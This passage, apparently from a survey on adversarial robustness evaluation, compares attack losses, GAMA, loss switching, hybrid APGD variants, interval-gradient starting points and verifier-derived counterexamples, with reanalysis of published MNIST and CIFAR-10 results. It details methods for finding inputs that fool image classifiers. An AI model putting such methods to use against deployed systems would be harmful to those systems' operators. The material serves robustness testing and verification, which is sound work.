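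Adaptive AutoAttack also makes the result for each image depend on the other images in the test set, which random restarts do not. It takes its starting directions from successful attacks on other images, and it uses a ranking to decide which images get more runs. The attack can therefore fail on an image in one test set and succeed on the same image in another.

### Losses as weights on the logits

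ODI has more in common with an ordinary attack than it first appears. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss that depends on the logits is itself a weighted sum of the logit gradients:

∇L = Σ (∂L/∂f_c) · ∇f_c

ODI draws the weights on the logits at random and keeps them fixed for a few steps, whereas an ordinary loss recomputes them from the current logits at each step. Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog, 1.9 for deer and −1.0 for frog.

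| Objective | Cat (correct) | Dog | Deer | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One possible ODI draw | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, so the step pushes towards dog and deer about equally. The margin loss puts all its positive weight on dog, although deer is only 0.1 behind. If the ball contains a counterexample for deer but none for dog, an attack that uses the margin loss may never find it. However, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when the network is very confident, as the previous section described.

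Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence. The cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero in almost every coordinate, and PGD failed. They divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate. For their own attack, APGD, they proposed a loss that is immune to such rescaling. It is called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

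DLR = −(f_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

This is the margin loss divided by a measure of how spread out the top logits are. It lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and is positive when it doesn't.

Since each loss can fail where another succeeds, an attacker might use one to find a promising region and another to finish the search.

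### The guided attack and its fading term

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues argue in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* that PGD's first steps may lead towards a wrong class that it cannot reach within the ball, even when another wrong class is within reach. Random noise helps only over many restarts. Aiming at every wrong class in turn solves the problem, but the computing time grows with the number of classes.

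Their attack, GAMA, adds a temporary term to the margin loss. Write p(x) for the network's class probabilities at x. The attack maximises

L(x′) = (highest wrong probability at x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the probabilities at the current point and at the original image. It rewards any change in the probabilities, whichever class gains. Its gradient weights each class by how far that class's probability has already moved, so a class that has started to rise gets a stronger push. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. The factor λ falls linearly to zero during the run, leaving only the margin. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) later analysed Sriramanan and colleagues' code and report, in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, that the extra term starts with 50 times the weight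 of the margin and vanishes after a quarter of the steps.

GAMA starts at a random corner of the ball. In the published pseudocode, the distance term compares the current probabilities with those at this corner instead of those at the original image. The distance and its gradient are therefore both zero at the first step, so the margin alone determines that step. In later steps, the distance term reinforces the change that the first step made.

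Sriramanan and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps per run. A single run of GAMA gave lower robust accuracy on every network than five runs of APGD with the DLR loss or five runs of FAB. On one widely used network, robust accuracy was 60.64% after five runs of APGD, 60.62% after five runs of FAB, and 59.81% after one run of GAMA. Four more runs of GAMA lowered robust accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.35 points across the ten networks. The result depended little on the random corner where a run began, which suggests that the first objective largely served the purpose of the random start.

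GAMA also differs from APGD in its starting noise, its use of probabilities instead of logits, and its step sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the fading term's effect. In separate tests on one network, Sriramanan and colleagues found that both the fading term and the corner start made the 100-step attack stronger.

### Changing the loss partway through

Antoniou and colleagues suspected that GAMA might succeed simply because its loss changes slightly at each step as λ falls, in which case any change of loss might help. They tested this with plain PGD, using a fixed step size and no added noise. The attack maximised one loss for the first 50 steps, then continued from the point it had reached and maximised another for the last 50.

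On 15 CIFAR-10 networks, running the attack with cross-entropy and then the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points compared with 100 steps on whichever loss worked better alone. The average gain was 0.81 points on six CIFAR-100 networks and 2.08 on four ImageNet networks. Switching from the margin loss to DLR made almost no difference. Both losses put most of their weight on the same two classes, so the switch barely changes the search direction.

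Starting with cross-entropy and ending with the margin was better than the reverse on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.21 to 0.94 points, although the reverse order still beat either loss alone. One plausible reason is that cross-entropy keeps several wrong classes as possible targets early in the search, while the margin concentrates on the leading one near the end.

To compare their three-loss version directly with GAMA, Antoniou and colleagues gave it the same step-size schedule. It did better than GAMA on 11 of the 15 networks, matched it on two and did slightly worse on two. Most differences were below 0.2 points. This supports their suspicion but doesn't settle it, since two attacks can perform equally well for different reasons. They say the question needs more experiments.

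### Hybrid APGD

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity switch losses much earlier in the attack. Their variant A divides APGD into an "initialization phase", which uses cross-entropy, and a main loop, which uses DLR.

Before its main loop, APGD computes the loss and its gradient at the starting point. If the network has random components, it averages the gradient over several passes. For an ordinary network, one pass is enough. In the code of Torchattacks, a library of attacks, this stage is marked as one forward and one backward pass. Variant A therefore uses cross-entropy for a single gradient and DLR for all the others.

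That gradient has a large effect because APGD's first step is 2ε, the full width of the ball. From any starting point, this step moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to one of its two limits. The signs of the cross-entropy gradient therefore determine the corner of the ball from which the main search continues, much as in FGSM. The random start affects the choice of corner only by changing some of those signs.

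Variant A+ adds a few more steps before the DLR search. At each of them it ranks the classes by their current logits, takes the tenth-ranked class t, and maximises the negative of the loss that targeted APGD would use to aim at t:

(f_y − f_t) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest logits)

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, t is the class that the network considers least likely. Pushing away from it looks counterproductive, because the numerator grows when the correct logit rises. The denominator reverses this. Suppose that the correct class has a logit of 5, the third and fourth classes average 2, and t has −3. Differentiating the ratio gives these weights:

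- correct class: −0.56
- tenth-ranked class: −0.33
- third- and fourth-ranked classes: +0.44 each
- all other classes, including the second-ranked: 0

The step therefore lowers the correct logit, and it raises the logits of the third- and fourth-ranked classes instead of the nearest competitor's. In effect, A+ begins with an ODI-like direction whose weights come from the class ranking. This may be why it helps, although Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not give this explanation. They also did not tune the choice of the tenth rank. On a dataset with 100 or 200 classes, the tenth-ranked class is near the top of the ranking, rather than last as it is with 10 classes.

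A+ stops these steps when the targets settle. It tracks the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class has not changed since the previous step, and switches to DLR at the first unusually large jump in that share. Later batches switch at the same step.

The table shows results for a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on clean images is 92.44%. The ball has a radius of 8/255, and each run has 100 steps. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if both the attack in that row and targeted APGD fail on it.

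| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time (seconds) | Robust accuracy with targeted APGD added |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 | 67.31% |
| APGD, DLR throughout | 68.23% | 276 | 67.27% |
| Variant A (cross-entropy, then DLR) | 67.67% | 276 | 67.28% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 | 67.25% |
| Variant B (DLR, then cross-entropy) | 69.55% | 274 | 67.30% |
| Targeted APGD alone | 67.29% | 1,938 | – |

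Variant A closes 60% of the gap between DLR and the targeted attack, and A+ closes 84%. Both take about a seventh of the targeted attack's time. A was also stronger than plain DLR, and A+ stronger than A, on all 12 combinations of network and perturbation limit that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested.

The advantage nearly disappears once the targeted attack runs too. The best combination, with A+, lowers robust accuracy to 67.25%, only 0.04 points (about four images in 10,000) below the targeted attack alone. Even this difference may be due to chance, because the targeted runs must have differed a little, perhaps in their random starts. Adding a second attack to the same targeted run cannot raise robust accuracy, yet the combination with cross-entropy gives 67.31%, above the 67.29% for the targeted attack alone. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing the DLR attack in AutoAttack with A or A+,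 but this would hardly change AutoAttack's final figure, because AutoAttack already includes targeted runs. The variants are more useful to someone who can run only the fast attack, for example when comparing many networks during development.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's figures don't quite support their conclusion that cross-entropy is the better loss for initialization. They infer this from the weakness of variant B, but that weakness comes from B's main loop, where cross-entropy is the poorer choice. B is still stronger than the plain cross-entropy attack, which has the same main loop, by 0.73 points here and by some margin on all eight networks where both ran. The cross-entropy and DLR searches each did better when the first gradient came from the other loss, which agrees with the finding of Antoniou and colleagues that either order beats a single loss.

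### A new start or a new optimiser?

One can describe the second half of any 100-step attack as a 50-step attack from an unusual starting point. Antoniou and colleagues similarly describe their own method as a more complicated form of initialization. How well this description fits an attack depends on what the first part passes on to the second.

PGD with a fixed step size carries only the current point from one step to the next, so a first phase can affect the rest of the run only through the point where it ends. With this kind of PGD, ODI and the two-loss attack choose a starting point, and another attack could continue from it. GAMA is a less clear example because its loss changes gradually, but once the extra term has vanished, the remaining three quarters of the run are an ordinary margin attack from the point where the first quarter ended. The conjugate gradient attack in the previous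 section clearly changes the optimiser instead. It alters the direction of every step, so its run cannot be divided into choosing a starting point and searching from it.

APGD makes it even harder to separate choosing a starting point from running the attack, because it keeps track of its previous move, its step size and the best point found so far. Croce and Hein describe the early part of a run as an exploration phase that looks for good initial points. In a 100-step run, the step size stays at 2ε for the first 22 steps. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there, so this standard attack chooses new starting points several times within one run.

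This memory also makes variant A harder to interpret. Cross-entropy is always positive, whereas DLR is never above zero while the network classifies the input correctly. If the code compares the first loss with the later ones, no later point can count as an improvement until the attack has succeeded, and each halving of the step size returns the search to its original starting point. Variant A would then repeatedly restart with smaller steps, as well as using a different first gradient. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not specify whether they reset the stored loss. Variant B does not have this problem, because any cross-entropy value exceeds the DLR value of a correctly classified starting point.

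Antoniou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that separates the effect of the starting point from the effect of using two losses. They compared their two-loss attack with a pair of separate attacks from the original image, one taking 50 steps on cross-entropy and the other 50 steps on the margin. An image counted as broken if either of the pair succeeded. The cross-entropy steps are identical in the two procedures, so the only difference is where the margin steps begin.

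On all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, starting the attack on the second loss where the cross-entropy steps ended worked better than running the two attacks separately, by 0.11 to 0.46 points and by 0.28 on average. The separate attacks were, on average, 0.77 points better than 100 steps on the stronger single loss. About three quarters of the total gain of 1.05 points therefore came from trying two losses, and about a quarter from the better starting point.

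## Starting points found with interval gradients

The attacks described so far all take their direction from the gradient at a single point, which describes only how the network behaves near that point. An interval gradient is the slope of bounds on the network's output that hold over a whole region of inputs. A group at Columbia University led by Shiqi Wang built an attack that uses interval gradients to move the starting point before PGD begins. The bounds come from two verifiers the group wrote in 2018.

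### Propagating lines instead of numbers

Plain interval bound propagation does not track which input produces each unit's limits. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example with two inputs, x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The units range from 11 to 27 and from 5 to 11, so plain intervals put the output between 0 and 22. But an output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in one unit and x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. Their verifier, ReluVal, uses symbolic interval propagation, which stores each unit's value as a formula in the inputs. Subtracting the two formulas gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

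This works because both units always receive positive inputs, which relu leaves unchanged. A unit whose input is always negative is just as easy, since it outputs zero. A unit that may be on or off is harder. Let z be the unit's input, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values of z in the region, with l below zero and u above it. ReluVal replaces the formula for such a unit with the interval from 0 to u, so later layers can no longer cancel terms that involve the unit.

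The group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps a formula. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose relu between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the relu graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. If l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 0.75 and the lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. Each line differs from the relu by at most 0.75, while ReluVal's interval can be off by as much as 3.

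*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the new bounds do not always lie inside the plain interval. In this example, the lower line falls to −0.75 at z = −1, although relu is never negative. But the new bounds keep z in the formula as a weighted sum of the pixels. On three fully connected MNIST networks, they more than halved the average width of the output range compared with naive interval arithmetic. On the smallest network, the width fell from 111.9 to 52.2.

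### The slope of the bounds

After the last layer, each output has a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the pixels. Wang and colleagues introduced the interval gradient in *MixTrain* as the slope that the two bounds share. If the bounds on an output are 2x and 2x + 3 for x between 0 and 1, the interval gradient is 2. For an image, it has one entry per pixel, like an ordinary gradient.

The lines are not always parallel. After the first hidden layer, a unit's input already has separate lower and upper lines, and Neurify computes l and u for each. If the lower line ranges from −2 to 2 and the upper from −1 to 3, the relu slopes are 0.5 and 0.75. Other kinds of bounds may not come in parallel pairs at all. For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose averaging the slopes of all n bounding formulas:

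g_I = (1/n) · Σ dEqᵢ/dx

Here Eqᵢ is the i-th bounding formula. Bounds of x and 3x + 1 would again give an interval gradient of 2.

The ordinary gradient multiplies by 1 for each unit that is on and by 0 for each unit that is off. The interval gradient instead multiplies by u/(u − l), the share of the unit's input range in which the unit is on. In a very small region no unit can switch, so the two gradients are the same. As the region grows, more units get a fraction between 0 and 1. In a huge region, the fraction for every unit in the first hidden layer approaches one half.

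Averaging ordinary gradients at random points would give a different result from the interval gradient. Suppose a unit sums 784 pixels with equal weights and its input ranges from −3 to 1 over the region. At a random point, the input is almost always close to −1, and zero is about 24 standard deviations away, so the unit would be off at virtually every sampled point. The interval gradient gives it a weight of 0.25 because some corners of the region turn it on. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that an earlier attack by He and colleagues could miss violations because it estimated the surroundings of an image by sampling.

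In the one-dimensional example from the first section, L(x) = 0.4·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 0.3), the radius changes the direction. At x = −0.05, just left of the original input, the ordinary gradient is −0.4, so PGD moves left to x = −1 and fails.

With a radius of 0.5, the region runs from −0.55 to 0.45. The input of the left unit, −x, ranges from −0.45 to 0.55, so its lines have a slope of 0.55 and it contributes 0.4 × (−0.55) = −0.22. The input of the right unit, x − 0.3, ranges from −0.85 to 0.15, so its lines have a slope of 0.15 and it contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. The interval gradient is the sum, +0.08.

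| Radius | Region | Left unit | Right unit | Interval gradient | Upper bound on loss | Certified (below 0.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0.5 | −0.55 to 0.45 | −0.22 | +0.30 | +0.08 | 0.30 | yes |
| 0.75 | −0.80 to 0.70 | −0.21 | +0.53 | +0.32 | 0.80 | no |

At a radius of 0.2, the right unit is off throughout the region, and the interval gradient still points the wrong way. At 0.5, the gradient points towards the violation, although the bound proves that the region contains no violation. At 0.75, the bound no longer rules out a violation, and the slope is clearly positive.

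This example makes the method look better than it is because the loss is convex. Each upper line joins the ends of one relu graph, so their sum joins the ends of the loss curve, and the upper bound equals the true maximum. Plain intervals would give an upper bound of 0.52 instead of 0.30 at a radius of 0.5, and would fail to certify the region. The interval gradient here is the difference between the losses at the two ends divided by the distance between the ends. An attacker could compute the loss at both ends directly in one dimension, but not at all 2⁷⁸⁴ corners of a region around an MNIST image.

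Interval gradients work less well on a curve with a peak in the middle, such as relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Over the region from −1 to 1, the lines give an upper bound of 0.75, which is 50% above the true maximum. The slopes of the lines for the two terms cancel, so the interval gradient is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, the bound would indicate a possible violation where none exists, and the gradient would give no direction for the search.

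### The interval attack

Wang and colleagues call their method the interval attack. On their code page, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe it as a way to find regions likely to contain adversarial examples and use them as starting points. It works as follows:

1. Take a small region around the current point and compute the output bounds over it.
2. If the bounds certify the region, multiply its radius by a fixed factor and compute them again. Stop when the bounds no longer rule out a counterexample, or when the radius reaches half of ε.
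3. Move the point along the interval gradient of that region, and clip it to the perturbation ball.
4. If the network misclassifies the new point, return it. Otherwise go back to the small radius and repeat, up to a set number of times.
5. Run PGD from the last point.

The attack grows the region to find the smallest radius at which the bounds allow a violation. A smaller region may leave out the part of the landscape that matters, as the radius of 0.2 did in the example. A larger one makes the bounds looser, and their slope may reflect that looseness rather than the network. With ε = 0.3, the cap limits the radius to about 0.15. If the bounds still certify the region at the cap, the attack uses the interval gradient anyway.

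Wang and colleagues explain on a poster about the attack that the interval gradient alone cannot converge to a maximum because of overestimation error in the bounds, so ordinary gradient steps have to finish the search.

The one-dimensional example has ε = 1, so the cap on the radius is 0.5. Suppose the radius starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of 2.5, and the step size α is 1. From x = −0.05, the bounds certify the region at radius 0.2, the radius grows to the cap, and the interval gradient of +0.08 moves the point to 0.03. The next step goes the same way, and its gradient of +0.272 moves the point to 0.302, just inside the range from which PGD succeeds. Both gradients moved the point towards that range even though neither region contained a violation.

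With these settings, the method moves every start that lies to the right of about −0.083 towards the violation, which raises the success rate of uniform random starts from 35% to 54%. Starts further left still fail because a region of radius 0.5 around them contains too little of the steep slope. Under the break-even rule for informed starts, the interval steps are worthwhile only if they increase the compute for a run by less than about 81%.

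The earlier version in *MixTrain* differs mainly in that it follows the gradient of a loss computed from the worst-case logits the bounds allow, while the 2019 pseudocode follows the gradient of the output bounds themselves. By the chain rule, the loss gradient weights each class's bound according to how strongly the worst-case logits favor that class. In both versions, the pseudocode begins at the original image, which would make every run identical until PGD starts. For their test with 100,000 runs per image, Wang and colleagues began the interval steps at random points instead.

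### Results on three MNIST networks

Wang and colleagues tested the attack with ε = 0.3 on three networks trained against PGD attacks, using 1,024 random test images. Two of the networks are fully connected, with two and five hidden layers. The third is a convolutional network that MadryLab, Aleksander Mądry's research group, released as a public challenge. *MixTrain* reports the results for the fully connected networks, and the 2019 paper adds those for the convolutional one.

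| Network | Hidden units | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Interval attack | Printed gain | Gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 1,024 | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43% | 43% |
| Five hidden layers | 10,240 | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 38% | 29% |
| MadryLab convolutional | 38,656 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 61% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues report a 38% gain over PGD for the five-layer network, but the correct figure is 29%. The 38% is the gain over the Carlini and Wagner attack (44.4 divided by 32.2 is 1.38). The same mistake appears in the earlier paper *MixTrain*, which gives the ratio as 1.38. Correcting it lowers the average gain from the published 47% to about 45%.

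Wang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same amount of time on each of the two fully connected networks. The interval attack's 20 interval steps took 53.9 seconds on the two-layer network and 466.5 seconds on the five-layer one. In that time, PGD made around 7,200 steps on the two-layer network and 42,000 on the five-layer one. One interval step therefore took about as long as 360 PGD steps on the two-layer network and 2,100 on the five-layer one.

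Matching the time makes this a much better test than a comparison of single runs. The gains of 17 and 10 percentage points correspond to about 174 and 102 images, far too many to be due to chance. However, Wang and colleagues do not specify how PGD used its steps. With their stated setting of 40 steps of size 0.01, it would have restarted about 180 times on the smaller network and 1,050 times on the larger. If PGD instead made one very long run, most of its steps were probably wasted near a local maximum, and PGD was too easy to beat.

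If PGD did make restarts, the break-even rule gives the success rate a single run of the interval attack would need to be worthwhile. On an image where a plain run succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 180 runs succeeds with a probability of 84%, so the interval run must do better than that. Where a plain run succeeds 0.1% of the time, the threshold falls to about 16% on the smaller network and 65% on the larger one. The interval attack therefore suits images on which random starts almost never work.

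The two images from the first section are of this kind. PGD failed on them from 100,000 random starts but succeeded from most interval-guided ones. From random starts, PGD mostly reached losses between 0 and 1, and the Carlini and Wagner attack's losses were similarly concentrated. The interval attack's losses were spread over a much wider range, and many were far higher.

On the two-layer network, the interval attack broke 17 percentage points more of the test images than PGD, so the interval attack succeeded and PGD failed on at least 17% of the test images. Some of these images may have needed only a few thousand random starts, so the result doesn't show that all of them would withstand 100,000.

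Wang and colleagues say the result on the two images refutes the claim by Mądry and colleagues that PGD is the "ultimate" first-order adversary. But the interval attack finds its starting points by bounding every layer over a region, which requires the network's weights and can't be done with only the loss and its gradient at individual points. The result therefore shows that much higher maxima can exist within reach of gradient steps, but not whether a purely first-order attack could find them with a reasonable amount of computation.

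### The MadryLab leaderboard

The third network allows a comparison with attacks by other groups. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, published a leaderboard of attacks on it, which accepted new entries until May 2022. Entrants submitted a perturbed copy of all 10,000 MNIST test images, and the organisers checked that every change was within ε = 0.3 and measured the network's accuracy. A difference of 0.01 percentage points in accuracy is one image. The table shows some of the entries and two results for tuned PGD from Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

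| Attack | Submitted | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run of 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Tuned PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps | not an entry | 89.03% |
| Interval attack, first entry | January 2019 | 88.59% |
| Interval attack, second entry | February 2019 | 88.42% |
| MultiTargeted combined with PGD | August 2019 | 88.36% |
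| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Tuned PGD, 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps | not an entry | 88.21% |
| PGD with ODI | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

These figures make the 61% gain on this network look much less impressive. The accuracy of 88.42% corresponds to an error of 11.58%, which matches the 11.6% success rate that Wang and colleagues report. But their PGD figure of 7.2% is close to the leaderboard's error for a single run (7.48%) and well below its error for 50 runs (10.38%). They mention equal running times only for the other two networks. The gain is 12% over the leaderboard's 50-run PGD and about 6% over the tuned version with the same number of steps. Using the 12% figure for this network would reduce the average gain over the three networks from about 45% to 28%.

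The interval attack was nevertheless the strongest on the leaderboard for a time. Its first entry beat a result of 88.79% from the distributionally adversarial attack, which optimises a whole distribution of inputs instead of single points. A week later, a new version of that attack took the lead back with 88.56%, and the second interval entry overtook it by 14 images. Gowal and colleagues still treated the interval attack as the best known when they overtook it in August 2019. (Another entry in the same family as the distributionally adversarial attack, with 88.06%, bears the impossible date of February 29, 2019. The year was probably 2020, since Gowal and colleagues would otherwise have had a stronger result to beat.)

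Random starts can also match or beat the interval attack if the attacker has enough compute. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD's optimiser, step size and loss, then ran it 1,800 times on each image with 1,000 steps per run. This broke 21 more images than the interval attack but took 1.8 million gradients per image, 360 times as many as the 50-run attack. With the same number of gradients, MultiTargeted left an accuracy of 88.43%, or one more image classified correctly than under the interval attack. The 88.36% on the leaderboard came from combining MultiTargeted with the ordinary margin loss.

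Gowal and colleagues concluded that the number of restarts matters much more on this network than the choice of loss. They measured how the logits' gradients varied between random points near the same image and found that the network is far from linear there. Square Attack's result is consistent with this, since it broke 17 more images than the interval attack without using gradients. When a network is this nonlinear, an attack can gain from better starting points, from many more starting points, or from not using gradients.

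PGD with ODI, which chooses its starts by pushing the logits in random directions, broke 29 more images than the interval attack. Tashiro and colleagues used 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps for this result, so ODI also needed a great deal of compute. It broke only 8 more images than tuned PGD from random noise, though with a little over half as many gradients. Neither the leaderboard nor the 2019 paper gives the interval attack's running time on this network, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds counterexamples with less compute.

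All the leading entries are close together. The interval attack and the best entry differ by 42 images out of 10,000, while one run of PGD and 50 runs differ by 290. The entries also differ in their losses, step sizes and number of runs, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the starting points.

### Larger networks

Memory is one obstacle to using interval gradients on larger networks. *MixTrain* reports that training a CIFAR-10 residual network with sound bounds, using an earlier method, could take around 300 gigabytes, compared with 7 megabytes for ordinary training. That network had about 32,000 hidden units, fewer than the MadryLab network on which the interval attack ran. Attacking one image at a time needs much less memory than training, so the figure does not rule out the attack. The running times are more directly relevant. The five-layer network has ten times as many hidden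 units as the two-layer one, and the ratio of interval-step time to PGD-step time was about six times as high.

Looser bounds may be the more serious problem. An overestimate in one layer widens the input ranges in the next, and the error can grow exponentially with depth. The bounds can also quickly stop being useful as the radius grows. In tests of Neurify on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, Wang and colleagues tried to settle 100 images with the two-line bounds alone. They settled all 100 at a radius of one grey level out of 255, 42 at a radius of five, and none at a radius of ten.

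For comparison, the cap in the MNIST attack is about 38 grey levels. On a network with bounds this loose, the region would stop growing long before the cap, whether or not it contained a counterexample. The interval gradient would cover only a small neighbourhood and differ less from the ordinary gradient, while taking far longer to compute. PGD training can make a network easier or harder to bound, so these figures do not apply directly to the networks that the interval attack broke.

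The gains may also be smaller on colour photographs. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly near each image, unlike the MadryLab MNIST network. Interval gradients add less where the ordinary gradient is already a good guide to most of the ball. On those CIFAR-10 networks, PGD's main weakness was its choice of target class, and targeting each wrong class separately helped more than restarting.

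Wang and colleagues tested the interval attack only on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues compare their results with the published accuracy of 88.42% but do not appear to have rerun the attack. The leaderboard's organisers checked the submitted images, so the counterexamples are genuine, but this check does not measure the running time or how much the interval steps contributed. A brief literature search found no later replication of the attack or use of it on a larger dataset.

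## Starting points supplied by neural network verifiers

The interval attack computes bounds on a network's output only to choose the direction of its next step, while a verifier computes the same kind of bounds to attempt a proof. Even when the proof fails, an attacker can use the bounds to find the input where they allow the largest violation, with almost no extra computation. The attacker can then test that input directly or start PGD from it.

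### Corner points of linear bounds

Suppose that a verifier has an upper bound on the loss, w·x′ + b, that holds throughout the ball. Like any linear function over a box, it is highest at the corner given by the signs of its coefficients:

x* = x + ε · sign(w)

This is the FGSM step with the slope of the bound in place of the gradient. The formula gives one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners of an MNIST ball without a search, and testing that corner takes one forward pass.

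In the one-dimensional example, L(x) = 0.4·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 0.3), the left unit adds at most 0.2 − 0.2x to the loss over the interval [−1, 1], and the right unit adds at most 0.7x + 0.7. The upper bound is therefore 0.5x + 0.9. It is highest at x = 1, where both the bound and the true loss equal 1.4. This exceeds the violation threshold of 0.5, so x = 1 is a true violation. PGD doesn't move when it starts at the original input, and it succeeds from only 35% of random starts.

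Most verifiers bound the margin from below instead of bounding the loss from above. The signs then flip, so the candidate is x − ε · sign(w), and it is a counterexample if its true margin is zero or negative.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares this corner with two other sources of candidates. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can search the verifier's whole approximation of the network. It is the most rigorous option, but its solvers typically run on CPUs and scale poorly. PGD is a common alternative, but the verifier cannot discard a region just because PGD fails to find a counterexample there. Finding the corner requires only a linear bound, which modern verifiers compute anyway. The paper uses the corner to guide further refinement, so the corner is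 useful even if the network classifies it correctly.

### Why many corners are false alarms

A candidate is spurious if the bound allows a violation there but the network gives the right answer. The curve relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) from the previous section gives an example on the ball [−0.8, 0.8] if any value above 0.45 counts as a violation. The curve peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5, so violations exist. But the upper bound, 0.125x + 0.5875, is highest at x = 0.8, where it reaches 0.69 and the true value is 0.2.

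The spurious corner is still a good starting point. The curve rises as x decreases from 0.8, so PGD with small steps climbs from there to the peak. PGD started from the original input at 0 does not move.

Spurious corners are common in deep networks because the bound adds up errors from many units. If a unit's output raises the loss, the bound replaces its ReLU with the upper line from the previous section. This line is exact only at the ends of the unit's input range and overstates the output most when the unit's input is zero. The unit reaches the upper end of this range only at inputs that match the signs of its weights.

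Suppose a unit in the first layer has 784 weights of equal size and an input range centred on zero. At a corner unrelated to those weights, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so the unit's input is typically within about 4% of the distance from zero to either end of its range. There, the line overstates the unit's output by nearly half its maximum. The candidate corner matches some units' weights better, but it cannot match those of hundreds of units at once. Later layers take these overstated values as inputs and add further errors.

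### New candidates from each split

A verifier that uses branch and bound has many chances to produce a better candidate. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for each sub-problem and discards those with a bound above zero, because they cannot contain a counterexample. It splits the others and computes new bounds, which have new slopes and therefore new corners to use as candidates.

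The simplest split divides the input box. The algorithm in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) halves the widest input interval and runs PGD within each half. Each run searches a smaller region, and the algorithm stops as soon as a run finds a counterexample. This works best for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds on an image classifier, and halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

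*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits the problem on the state of a ReLU unit. One sub-problem contains the inputs that turn the unit on, and the other contains those that turn it off. The unit is exactly linear in both, so it no longer adds error to the bound. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU, the whole network is linear, and linear programming can find the true minimum margin.

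The table applies both kinds of split to the curve above.

| Sub-problem | Upper bound | Candidate | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval, −0.8 to 0.8 | 0.69 | x = 0.8 | 0.2 | spurious |
| Input split: −0.8 to 0 | 0 | none needed | 0 | certified |
| Input split: 0 to 0.8 | 0.58 | x = 0.8 | 0.2 | spurious |
| ReLU split: right unit off (x ≤ 0.5) | 0.50 | x = 0.5 | 0.5 | violation |
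| ReLU split: right unit on (x ≥ 0.5) | 0.50 | x = 0.5 | 0.5 | violation |

The ReLU split succeeds immediately because it cuts the interval exactly at the peak. In an image classifier, a ReLU split cuts the ball along a slanted or bent surface, and the corner obtained from the bound may lie outside the sub-problem. An attacker can still use that corner, since any misclassified point in the original ball is a counterexample.

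### Gradient searches in OVAL and VeriNet

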